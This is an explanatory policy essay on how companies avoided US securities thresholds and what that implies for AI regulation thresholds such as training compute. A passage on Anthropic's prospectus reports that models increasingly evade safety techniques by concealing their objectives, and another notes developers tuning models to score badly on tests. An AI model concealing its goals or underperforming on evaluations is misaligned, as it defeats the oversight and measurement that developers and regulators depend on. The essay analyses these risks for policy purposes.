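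Companies have argued most about the auditor's report on internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate. For example, one employee might approve payments and another record them, so that neither can easily hide a theft. Managers of all reporting companies must assess these controls, with a short grace period for new companies. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires larger companies to pay an outside auditor to examine the controls. That duty applies to companies with accelerated filer status, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *SEC Amendment to Accelerated Filer Definition* (2020).

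The overlap grew partly by accident. In 2018 the SEC raised the float limit for smaller reporting companies from $75 million to $250 million but left the definition of an accelerated filer unchanged (Securities Law Blog, *SEC Adopts Amendments To Accelerated And Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, 2020). Some companies then belonged to both groups, so they had light disclosure duties but still needed a full auditor's report. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million from the auditor's report. The SEC (2020) said this would reduce unnecessary costs while protecting investors.

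The revenue test helps a biotechnology company that investors value at $500 million but that has no medicine to sell. It would also help an AI laboratory with valuable shares, a capable model and few customers. The test is defensible for accounting controls, because a company with little revenue has fewer transactions to get wrong, but that reasoning doesn't apply to safety controls.

According to Deloitte's *SEC Expands Qualifications for Nonaccelerated Filer Status*, a company's float on the last business day of its second quarter helps determine its status at the end of the year. To enter either accelerated tier, the company must also have reported for at least 12 months and filed one annual report.

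To move down a tier, a company needs a float well below that tier's entry threshold. Fenwick's *SEC Reduces Burdens on Smaller Reporting Companies by Amending Accelerated Filer Definitions* explains that the gap stops companies from repeatedly switching status because of small changes in their share price. Since 2020, the exit threshold has been 80% of the entry threshold, or $560 million for large accelerated filers and $60 million for accelerated filers. An accelerated filer can also move down if its revenue falls enough to meet the revenue test.

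Emerging growth status lasts about five years after a company first sells shares to the public. It ends sooner if annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if the company issues more than $1 billion in non-convertible debt within three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer. Congress set the original revenue limit at $1 billion in the JOBS Act and required the SEC to adjust it for inflation every five years.

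### A company that grows and then shrinks

Suppose a software company sells shares to the public and qualifies as an emerging growth company. The table covers six years of this example, ignoring short lags before some changes take effect.

| Year | Float | Revenue | Status | Auditor's report on internal controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 million | $60 million | Non-accelerated, smaller reporting and emerging growth | No |
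| 2 | $400 million | $80 million | The same | No |
| 3 | $500 million | $150 million | Accelerated and emerging growth | No |
| 4 | $900 million | $250 million | Large accelerated | Yes |
| 5 | $600 million | $260 million | Large accelerated | Yes |
| 6 | $520 million | $240 million | Accelerated | Yes |

In year 2 the float is above $250 million, but low revenue keeps the company in the lighter tiers. In year 3 it has to file its annual report sooner and include more years of accounts, although emerging growth status still exempts it from the auditor's report and fuller pay disclosure. In year 4 its share price rises, which permanently ends that exemption. In year 5 the float falls below $700 million but not below the exit threshold, so nothing changes.

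The company has nearly the same float in years 3 and 6, yet it needs the auditor's report only in year 6. Two companies of equal size can have different duties depending on their past whenever rules give new companies time to adjust or set different thresholds for entry and exit. In return, the company can budget for its duties and doesn't have to hire auditors one year and dismiss them the next.

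### The proposals of 2026

The SEC put a simpler set of tiers on its agenda in 2025 and published the proposal on 19 May 2026. The proposal would abolish the accelerated filer and smaller reporting company categories, leaving large accelerated filers and all other filers. The large tier would begin at a float of $2 billion. Companies below it would no longer need the auditor's report on internal controls and could use the lighter disclosure rules now available to smaller and emerging growth companies. Those with assets of $35 million or less would also get 30 extra days to file their annual reports.

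The company in the table would therefore never leave the lighter tier. Its status would also depend less on a single day's share price, because the SEC would average the price over ten trading days and require a company to meet the threshold two years in a row. *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that emerging growth status would survive because Congress created it by statute. However, that status would make much less difference.

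One reason for the change is that the SEC has never adjusted the $700 million threshold. The large tier covered 18% of companies when the SEC created it, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*. It now covers 35.4% of companies and 98.8% of public float. The proposed tier would cover 19.2% of companies and 93.5% of float. About 970 of the 5,976 companies in the SEC's data would leave the top tier, but they account for only about 5% of the float.

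AI legislators could set thresholds in the same way. If they wanted detailed usage reports to cover 90% of chatbot use, they could rank chatbots from most to least used and set the threshold where their combined share reached 90%. They would have to repeat the calculation regularly, because a fixed number of users would represent a different share of use as the market grew. The method suits harms that add up across users, but not catastrophic risk, because the one dangerous model might be in the remaining 10%.

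According to HSF Kramer's *The SEC proposed simplification of filer status* (2026), the SEC expects lighter disclosure duties to persuade more companies to go public, which it believes would more than make up for the information lost. That argument works only for duties that companies can avoid by staying private, so it wouldn't support lighter AI safety duties if those applied to every capable developer.

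Another proposal, from 5 May, would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that companies of any size could choose this. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups including the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients.

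Neither proposal has changed the rules in force. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published on 24 November, still described twice-yearly reporting as a proposal and argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms. The official form that Anthropic used in October still listed all five filer statuses.

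### Anthropic joins the lowest tier

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. Yet on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic ticked the box for a non-accelerated filer, the same box that a company with a $10 million float would tick.

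Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, was in the lighter tier because it had not yet reported for 12 months. It was far too large to be an emerging growth company, since its revenue had reached $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025. Under the current rules, it should become a large accelerated filer at the end of 2027, provided its float stays above $700 million. The SEC's proposal would extend the waiting period from 12 months to 60, keeping Anthropic in the lighter tier until the end of 2031. Until then, no auditor would have to examine its internal controls.

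A waiting period makes some sense for financial reporting. A new company needs time to build its accounting department, and investors who distrust the company can wait to buy. People a dangerous model might harm don't have that choice. An AI law could reasonably give a fast-growing company a year to start publishing usage figures, but a developer should have its safety tests ready before it releases a model.

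### What the prospectus reveals

Much of the filing covers money and control. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), and reported a loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing convertible notes as the company's value rose, and that cash flow was positive. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Outsiders previously had to guess at many of these figures, which are useful both to investors and to anyone judging the company's market power.

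The prospectus also explains how voting power is divided. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to explain its voting structure to the public in this way, although that structure affects whether anyone could stop a chief executive from releasing an unsafe model.

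Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, could undermine that work. Anthropic also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure the problem "may decline as a result".

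This is more than many developers have volunteered about internal use, and SB 53 would keep the corresponding risk summaries confidential. But the passages Nolan quotes are general, so a reader learns that concealment is a problem without learning how often a particular model concealed something or in which tests.

Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz thinks they play down the danger, because they mention existential risk only briefly and treat misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem. The two judgments are compatible, since the warnings are unusual for a company going public but still mild compared with the 10–25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given of AI destroying humanity.

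### Information that matters to investors

The general standard in securities law is materiality. Under the Supreme Court's test from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. The standard lets the law cover dangers its drafters did not foresee, and it spares companies from reporting every trivial fault. Its weakness for AI policy is that it judges importance only from a shareholder's point of view.

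Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the prospectus counts harms for what they might cost Anthropic, not for what they do to other people. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. Some of his other examples are less persuasive as criticism of this filing because they concern other organisations' systems, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands. But the skills example identifies a real gap, because if a hospital's doctors get worse at reading scans, the hospital may keep paying for the software and Anthropic's shareholders may lose nothing.

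Materiality can also push disclosure in the wrong direction, because the same harm to victims is less likely to be material when the company responsible is larger. Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million in damage that its developer has to pay for. For a developer with $50 million in yearly revenue, that is 20% of revenue and almost certainly material. For one earning $32.6 billion a year, twice Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, it is about 0.03%. The larger company might still have to disclose the accident if it pointed to a serious fault in its main product, but the sum alone would rarely be enough.

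An AI law that borrowed the standard would therefore need to change whose interests count. It could require developers to disclose information that would matter to a reasonable user, affected person or regulator, and to always report harm at or above a set level. Otherwise, a graded law would let the largest developers report fewer accidents of any given size.

Anthropic already has some duties towards other readers because it is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort more than results. He proposes a "Public Risk Statement" that would explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule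 it. An outsider could test those claims by interviewing the people who do the checking, which makes the claims more useful than another general warning.

### Liability and outside checks

The SEC doesn't vouch for a prospectus. Anthropic's cover page states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Investors rely instead on auditors and the threat of lawsuits.

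Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in a registration statement without proving that the company knew about it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question what the company writes. For statements in later reports, investors generally have to prove that a falsehood was knowing or reckless.

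If a hidden defect pushed Anthropic's shares 10% below their $83 offer price, buyers who paid $81.3 billion in total could claim about $8.1 billion in damages. Liability under securities law grows automatically with the size of the offering, while SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is the same for every large developer.

Strict liability can also make disclosures less useful, because a company that might have to pay for leaving something out has good reason to include everything. Mowshowitz describes filings of this kind as mostly repetitious boilerplate. Readers can't tell from a list of every conceivable hazard which ones the company's own tests found most likely. Anthropic even warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". But courts can treat a warning that something might happen as misleading if it has already happened,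 which gives companies some reason to be specific.

Legislators could reduce the padding in AI disclosures by attaching strict liability to checkable facts, such as which tests a developer ran and the results. Developers could be liable for forecasts only if they knew the forecasts were unfounded or were reckless about whether they were. They would then risk less by publishing an honest but uncertain estimate of danger.

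A review like the auditor's report on internal controls seems a suitable requirement for the top tier. An evaluator who examines how a developer chooses its tests, records failures and decides on a release can judge whether the developer's other safety reports deserve trust, beyond what testing one model would show. This review would need stricter independence than financial audits often have, since a developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one.

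## How companies stayed below the securities thresholds

To stay below the thresholds in securities law, American companies have grouped many investors under one name, bought out small shareholders, borrowed money instead of issuing shares, and postponed going public. Most of this was legal. Listed companies publish their float every year, which has let economists estimate how many avoided a threshold and roughly what that was worth to them.

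### Thousands of investors, one holder of record

Until 2012, the registration threshold was 500 holders of record. In January 2011, when Facebook was still private, Goldman Sachs planned to offer Facebook shares to wealthy clients through a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. The clients would own stakes in the vehicle, which would own the shares. Fortune (2011) explained that the vehicle might pool money from thousands of clients and still count as one investor. If 3,000 clients had each put in $500,000, the vehicle could have bought $1.5 billion of shares while adding only one holder of record.

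Under an SEC rule against this kind of arrangement, the people behind the vehicle count as holders if the company knows, or has reason to know, that investors are holding its shares in a particular form "primarily to circumvent" the registration duty. The word "primarily" makes the rule hard to enforce. A legal briefing on Mondaq notes that a vehicle can have other purposes, such as sparing the company from dealing with hundreds of new shareholders or keeping their votes together. A company can almost always name a purpose like these, and the SEC would then have to show that it was secondary.

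By December 2011 the SEC had rarely invoked the rule and had never used it against a vehicle like Goldman's, according to the Illinois State Bar Association (2011). Smaller firms, including GreenCrest Capital and Felix Investments, were meanwhile creating similar funds to buy shares in private companies, as the law firm Hunton noted.

Goldman withdrew its offer of up to $1.5 billion in shares to US clients, saying that the level of media attention might be incompatible with the rules for a private sale (Primack 2011, *Goldman Sachs*). Ervin Cohen & Jessup's *The “Facebook Problem,” Secondary Market Trading and the 500 Shareholder Rule* describes a $450 million investment that went through a vehicle and counted as a single holder. The law firm thought Facebook would eventually have passed 500 holders anyway, so the vehicle could delay registration but probably not prevent it. Facebook went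 public in May 2012.

Companies could also delay registration after passing the limit. Sjostrom explains in *Questioning the 500 Equity Holders Trigger* that they counted their holders on the last day of the financial year and then had 120 days to register. A company that passed the limit in February could therefore wait until the end of April the following year, about 14 months later.

The SEC could have counted the real owners. It already did so for foreign companies that wanted to leave the reporting system, and one of its advisory committees recommended the same for American companies in 2006 (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, 2008). Congress instead raised the limit to 2,000 holders in 2012. It also told the SEC to examine whether it needed new tools to enforce the rule against circumvention (Holland & Knight, *JOBS Act Section 504 Report on Authority to Enforce Exchange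 Act Rule*, 2012).

### Going dark

The same way of counting helps companies that want to stop reporting. A company with fewer than 300 holders of record can usually deregister. In what investors call "going dark," it stops filing accounts with the SEC, but its shares can keep trading through dealers.

Many companies can deregister without changing anything, because thousands of their investors hold shares through a few brokers. Others must first reduce their number of holders of record, often with a reverse split. Suppose a company has 450 holders of record, 200 of whom own fewer than 1,000 shares each. It exchanges every 1,000 old shares for one new share and pays cash to anyone left with less than one share. That leaves 250 holders, few enough for the company to deregister.

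Leuz and colleagues identified 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, 68 of which had used a reverse split or similar transaction to get below 300 holders. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the number of companies going dark rose from 67 in 2002 to 198 in 2003, after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Niagara Corp., a steel manufacturer with nearly $300 million in yearly sales, followed in 2004, announcing the move minutes after it reported healthy increases in sales and earnings.

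Managers usually said they were leaving to save money. This was plausible for many of them, because the companies that left were smaller, more indebted and in greater financial distress than those that could have left but stayed. In an average year, 2.8% of eligible companies left. A company at the 75th percentile on a standard measure of distress was 1.7 percentage points more likely to leave than one at the 25th.

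But share prices fell by roughly 10% on average when companies announced the decision. Leuz and colleagues suggest that investors may have taken it as a sign that the company was doing worse than they had thought and had no plans to raise money for growth. Investors may also have suspected that insiders wanted less scrutiny. This second explanation fits the evidence that companies with spare cash, few good uses for it and weak boards were especially likely to leave, and that their shares fell further. Marosi and Massoud (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, likewise found that compliance costs and insider ownership mattered.

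The companies' later behavior also suggests that cost wasn't their only motive. Only 44 of the 484 posted financial statements online, although putting existing accounts on a website costs very little, and 22 told the researchers that they would send them by mail. In mid-2005, 417 of the companies were still trading, so most still had outside investors who could have used the information.

### Keeping the float under $75 million

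Companies that remained in the reporting system could still avoid some of its duties. From 2004, those with a public float of at least $75 million had to pay an auditor to examine their internal controls. The SEC repeatedly postponed this duty for smaller companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Until December 2005, a company that had crossed the threshold could return to the lighter tier only by keeping both its float and its revenue below $25 million for two years in a row. The SEC then changed the requirement to a float below $50 million.

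A company can keep its float down by borrowing instead of selling new shares. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes this incentive to borrow. A company can also use spare cash to buy back shares or pay dividends, or publish bad news just before the yearly test date at the end of its second quarter.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies in the lighter tier with somewhat larger ones, before and after Sarbanes-Oxley, and found signs of several of these methods. In their 2008 draft, the law made companies in the lighter tier about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million one year later. These companies also invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders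 held and released more bad news in the second quarter.

The finding on investment is the most worrying, because a cancelled factory harms society more than a different mix of debt and shares. It is also disputed. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, studied companies close to three float thresholds. In their 2022 draft, companies just below a threshold had more debt than those just above it, but they didn't invest less or have more inside ownership. In the draft, Ewens, Xiao and Xu also question whether reporting low second-quarter earnings could have helped companies stay below a threshold, since companies usually announce those earnings after the test date.

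Ewens and colleagues' comparison is better suited to detecting avoidance because it focuses on companies near the threshold and uses years without a threshold as a check. Gao and colleagues studied the whole lighter tier, where the median float was only about $25 million, although they found stronger reactions among companies closer to $75 million. The evidence that companies borrowed more to stay small is therefore firmer than the evidence that they gave up good projects.

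A company can also change its reported float without changing its finances. The float excludes shares owned by "affiliates", meaning people or firms that control the company or share control with it. Many companies treat any holder of at least 10% as an affiliate, while others use 5%. Suppose a company has 10 million shares priced at $9, of which directors own 1 million and an investment fund owns 800,000, or 8%. With the 10% cutoff, the fund counts as an outsider and the float is $81 million. With the 5% cutoff, the fund counts as an affiliate, so the float falls to $73.8 million and no auditor has to examine the company's controls.

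*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) cites a study of 716 companies, which found that those expecting higher compliance costs counted more shares as affiliated. Some of these choices may have been honest, because deciding who controls a company takes judgment.

Avoidance also makes the law's effects harder to measure. Comparing companies just above a threshold with similar companies just below it can mislead, because some of those below are there because they expected the duty to be expensive. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, avoided this problem by using companies' floats from 2002, before they had any reason to adjust them. He found that the duty made reported earnings more conservative but reduced the market value of small companies overall. Ewens and colleagues' draft cites his estimate that the duty raised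 audit fees by 98%.

### How economists estimate bunching

To measure bunching, economists have to work out how many companies would have been just below a threshold if it hadn't existed. Dharmapala collected about 161,000 yearly float figures from company reports for 1993 to 2015, and concentrated on floats between $50 million and $150 million. For the years after Sarbanes-Oxley, his main calculation goes as follows:

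1. Count the reports in each $1 million band of float.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands from $66 million to $83 million, where avoidance could distort them.
3. Use the curve to predict how many reports there should be between $66 million and $75 million. The answer is 1,121.
4. Subtract this from the actual number, 1,272, which leaves an excess of 151.
5. Divide the excess by the average predicted count per band, about 125. The result, 1.2, means that companies reduced their float by up to about $1.2 million to stay below the line.

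The same test shows no bunching before Sarbanes-Oxley, so companies probably had no other reason to stay just below $75 million. Nearly all the excess comes from 2003 to 2009. It later disappeared, possibly because the audit regulator introduced a new standard in 2007, apparently to make the reviews cheaper.

Dharmapala considers the bunching below the threshold modest and doubts that the duty was as burdensome as companies said. But he warns that bunching may also be modest when compliance is expensive, if avoiding the duty costs even more.

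Ewens and colleagues try to separate these causes by estimating the cost of avoidance. Their model assumes that companies stay below a threshold by replacing shares with debt, which leaves them with more debt than they would otherwise want. The cost rises roughly with the square of the percentage by which a company cuts its float, so a 20% cut costs about four times as much as a 10% cut. For a company of a certain size above the threshold, avoidance and compliance cost the same. If economists can find out how large that company would have been without the rule, they can calculate its cost of avoidance and therefore its cost of compliance.

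Because share prices fluctuate, companies can't aim for exactly $74.9 million. Ewens and colleagues therefore look for an excess over a wider range, using years without the threshold as the comparison. They found bunching at all three real thresholds and none at three arbitrary values with no legal significance. The 2022 draft gives these estimates:

| Float threshold and years studied | What crossing it brought | Float at which avoidance and compliance cost the same | Net yearly cost of compliance for that company |
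|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million, 2003–2007 | Internal control duties and earlier deadlines | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, 2012–2018 | Loss of emerging growth status | $838 million | $710,000 |

At the $75 million threshold, some companies would therefore have cut their float by as much as $20 million, compared with $1.2 million in Dharmapala's calculation. The two studies cover different years and companies, and they interpret the data differently. Dharmapala assumes that every company can respond and stops just below the threshold. Ewens and colleagues allow for companies that cut their float more than necessary or can't respond at all. Dharmapala objects that their cost estimates depend on strong assumptions, especially that companies manage their float entirely through debt. Both studies find that avoidance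 happened, but the dollar figures are much less certain.

### What compliance cost

Companies' own estimates are even less reliable. The 2022 draft describes a survey in which companies with floats of about $75 million put the initial cost of earlier filing deadlines anywhere from $12,500 to $5 million. In another survey, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for the internal control rules, about four times the estimate in the table. Part of the gap exists because the table's estimate subtracts benefits to the company, such as cheaper capital. Companies that wanted the rules relaxed may also have exaggerated their costs.

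In the published version of their study, Ewens and colleagues estimate that each set of rules costs companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. For the median listed company, the total is 4.3%, or between 2.1% and 6.3% under other assumptions. This is the present value of all future costs. In the draft, the median company had a float of $102 million and paid $293,000 a year. At a 7% discount rate, paying that sum indefinitely is equivalent to paying about $4.2 million today, or 4.1% of the float.

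Small companies paid more in proportion to their size. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, median audit fees in 2004 among companies that filed internal control reports were 1.14% of revenue for those worth up to $75 million and 0.13% for those worth more than $1 billion. The surveys in Ewens and colleagues' draft suggest that a company with ten times the float pays about 2.9 times as much to comply with the internal control rules. This supports lighter duties on small companies in general, although safety reports for AI models may have a different balance of fixed and variable costs.

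### Staying private

The surest way to avoid public reporting is to raise money privately, and the higher limit on the number of holders made this easier. According to a Widener Law blog, SEC staff found that about 87% of the companies then reporting because of their number of holders would not have had to register under the new limit. Many still had to keep reporting because the threshold to stop was much lower, so the change mattered more for companies that had not yet registered.

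The 87% figure shows how much narrower the rule became, but not how many large companies stayed private as a result. The number of listed US companies has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, according to Columbia Business School, but Ewens and colleagues attribute only about 7.3% of the decline in new listings to the regulatory costs they measured. They think the growth of venture capital and private equity mattered more, because companies can now raise large sums without selling shares to the public. However, their estimate covers the float thresholds and doesn't isolate the effect of the holder limit. Companies can become very large before they report, as Anthropic did, but the higher holder limit isn't the only reason.

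### What the exemptions achieved

Lighter duties did help some companies. Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced it would postpone the internal control rules. The JOBS Act of 2012, which created emerging growth status, also seems to have encouraged companies to go public. *The JOBS Act and IPO volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) estimated that the act led to 21 additional listings a year, an increase of 25%. According to Morrison Foerster, listings rose by 50% in the two years after the act, compared with 14% in other countries.

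The JOBS Act reduced the amount companies had to disclose, and it also let them submit draft documents to the SEC confidentially and sound out large investors before committing to a public sale. *The JOBS Act and IPO volume* found the largest increase in IPOs among companies that had the most to lose from revealing information to competitors, such as biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. Keeping plans private until a listing looked likely may have mattered more to them than a shorter annual report. If so, changing when a company discloses something, and to whom, could achieve more than exempting the company altogether.

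*The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) found little evidence that the measurable costs of listing fell in the first three years for companies that used the lighter rules. Larger companies newly eligible for reduced disclosure sold their shares further below the price they then reached on the market, perhaps because investors knew less about them.

The exemption from the auditor's report also had costs. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that misreported internal controls led to losses of $719 million. Some companies had told investors that their controls worked when they didn't, and had no auditor to correct them.

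Avoidance was small compared with the number of companies near the threshold. Dharmapala's 151 excess reports make up about 12% of the reports between $66 million and $75 million, but only 1.5% of the roughly 10,000 he analysed for the years after Sarbanes-Oxley. The excess averages about 12 reports a year over the whole period. Even if all these companies had escaped an audit they should have had, most of the exempt companies would still have been ones that Congress and the SEC wanted to help.

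That is less reassuring for AI, because very few developers train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. If just one of them avoided the threshold, a large share of the risk could go uncovered. Regulators also couldn't detect this by looking for bunching below the threshold. Dharmapala considered even his set of 161,000 reports smaller than ideal for that method, and a dozen developers are too few to form a smooth curve. A regulator would have to examine each developer near the threshold.

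### Avoidance, real change and false reporting

These methods differ in what they do to the company and in how close they come to breaking the law.

| Method | What changes | When it becomes unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Putting many investors in one vehicle | The number of holders on record | The company doesn't register although it knows that avoiding registration is the vehicle's main purpose |
| Treating a large shareholder as an affiliate | The reported float | The company knows that the shareholder has no control over it |
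| Releasing bad news before the test date | The share price, perhaps briefly | The news is false or misleading |
| Replacing shares with debt | The company's finances | Not unlawful in itself |
| Buying out small holders and going dark | Ownership and the information available to investors | The company stops filing without meeting the conditions |
| Raising money privately | Who can invest | The company passes the holder limit and doesn't register |

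A more careful count would expose a misclassified shareholder, but it would do nothing about a company that had actually borrowed more. Punishing that company would make little sense, because the float it reports is accurate. The harm comes from the incentive to take on debt it wouldn't otherwise want.

Researchers know least about false reporting. The bunching method can't identify which of the 1,272 reports make up the excess, let alone which companies lied. Leuz and colleagues think few companies stop filing when they aren't allowed to, because exchanges and other trading venues check whether filings are up to date. Nobody makes a comparable routine check on whether a shareholder really controls a company.

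### What made the thresholds easy to game

Companies had a lot of control over the numbers that determined their duties. They kept the list of holders, decided who was an affiliate and chose how to raise money. An outsider could check the share price but often couldn't tell who had invested through a vehicle or how much influence a large shareholder had. AI developers similarly calculate their own training compute, and online platforms report their own user counts.

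The law also measured these numbers on a single day each year, so a company needed a low share price only on that day. Later changes didn't count until the following year. California's SB 53 is less exposed to this problem because it uses revenue for a whole year, which a developer can't reduce with one well-timed announcement.

Finally, the requirements rose sharply at a single threshold. A company with a float of $74.9 million needed no auditor's report on its controls, while one with $75 million needed a full report and might have to keep paying for years, because the exit threshold was much lower. In Ewens and colleagues' model, a larger jump in costs makes avoidance worthwhile for companies farther above the threshold. The cost of avoidance rises with roughly the square of the distance, so if a duty costs four times as much, companies about twice as far above the threshold have reason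 to avoid it.

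## Measuring capability: training compute and test results

Sorting AI models by capability is harder than sorting companies by the value of their shares, because capability has no agreed unit. Training compute is the usual proxy. The main alternative is to test what a model can do and base duties on the results.

### Four families of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds for AI developers into four families. Developer-level thresholds use a property of the company, such as its headcount. Cost-level thresholds use the resources that went into a model, such as training compute. Model-level thresholds use a property of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Impact-level thresholds use the model's effect on the world, such as the number of businesses that depend on it. US law already sets a threshold similar to the model-level kind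 for children's products. Laboratories test the products, and no accessible part may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead.

Bommasani and colleagues add three practical tests: when the developer can know the quantity, how well anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these tests to one quantity from each family.

| Quantity | When the developer knows it | How well anyone can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it |
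|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | At any time | Easily | Usually, from company records |
| Training compute | Roughly, before training starts | Fairly well, once everyone counts the same things | Only with records of the hardware used |
| Test scores | After training | Well for some abilities, poorly for others | Yes, if they can run the model |
| Number of users | After release | Poorly if others can download and run the model | Partly |

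A developer needs to know early whether a law covers it, because the law can't require precautions during training if the developer learns only after release that it is covered. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether the law applies, because a company that decides this for itself may decide that it isn't covered. An earlier AI rule in New York left that decision to companies, and most of them published nothing.

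### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: two to predict the next token, and four to work out how to adjust the parameter after comparing the prediction with the real text. The usual estimate is therefore:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

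Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's 10²⁶. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. The larger example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

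"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, give this design as one reason why capable models now need fewer operations. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses only 40 billion of them for each token would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the figure for the 400-billion-parameter model, even though the mixture of experts model has two and a half times as many parameters.

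### Why legislators chose compute

When the EU and the Biden administration adopted compute thresholds, researchers had good evidence that more compute produced better models. They had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute used in training and the size of a model's prediction errors. Models with smaller errors usually did better on practical tasks.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the approach in detail. A developer can estimate compute before training, so a law can require it to secure the model from the start of training. A company that rents out the hardware can verify the figure without seeing the model's design or data. They also argued that compute is hard to game. A developer can adjust its model to score badly on a particular test without losing much ability, but cutting compute without changing its methods makes the model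 worse.

Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments. A threshold at either level would exempt most universities and small start-ups. But the number of operations a dollar could buy was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies.

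Training compute is an indirect measure of a model's danger. It predicts the model's errors, the errors predict its abilities, and the abilities predict its risks, but each prediction is imperfect. The last is the weakest, because the harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

### What the count leaves out

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a smaller model, o1-mini. Both had learned to reason at length in writing before answering. o1-mini came close to o1 in competition mathematics and programming, although it knew less about other subjects. Epoch AI thinks training probably took more than 10²⁵ operations for o1 and fewer for o1-mini. If so, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would separate two models with similar abilities in some of the subjects that matter most for cybersecurity.

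Reasoning models also use far more computing power when they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10¹³ operations for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times as many. The user may get a much better answer, but the model's training compute stays at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

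The laws that use compute thresholds don't count the computation a model does when it is used. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that heavy computation at that stage could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do something that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations. He adds that software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory can turn a modest model into a capable agent without further training.

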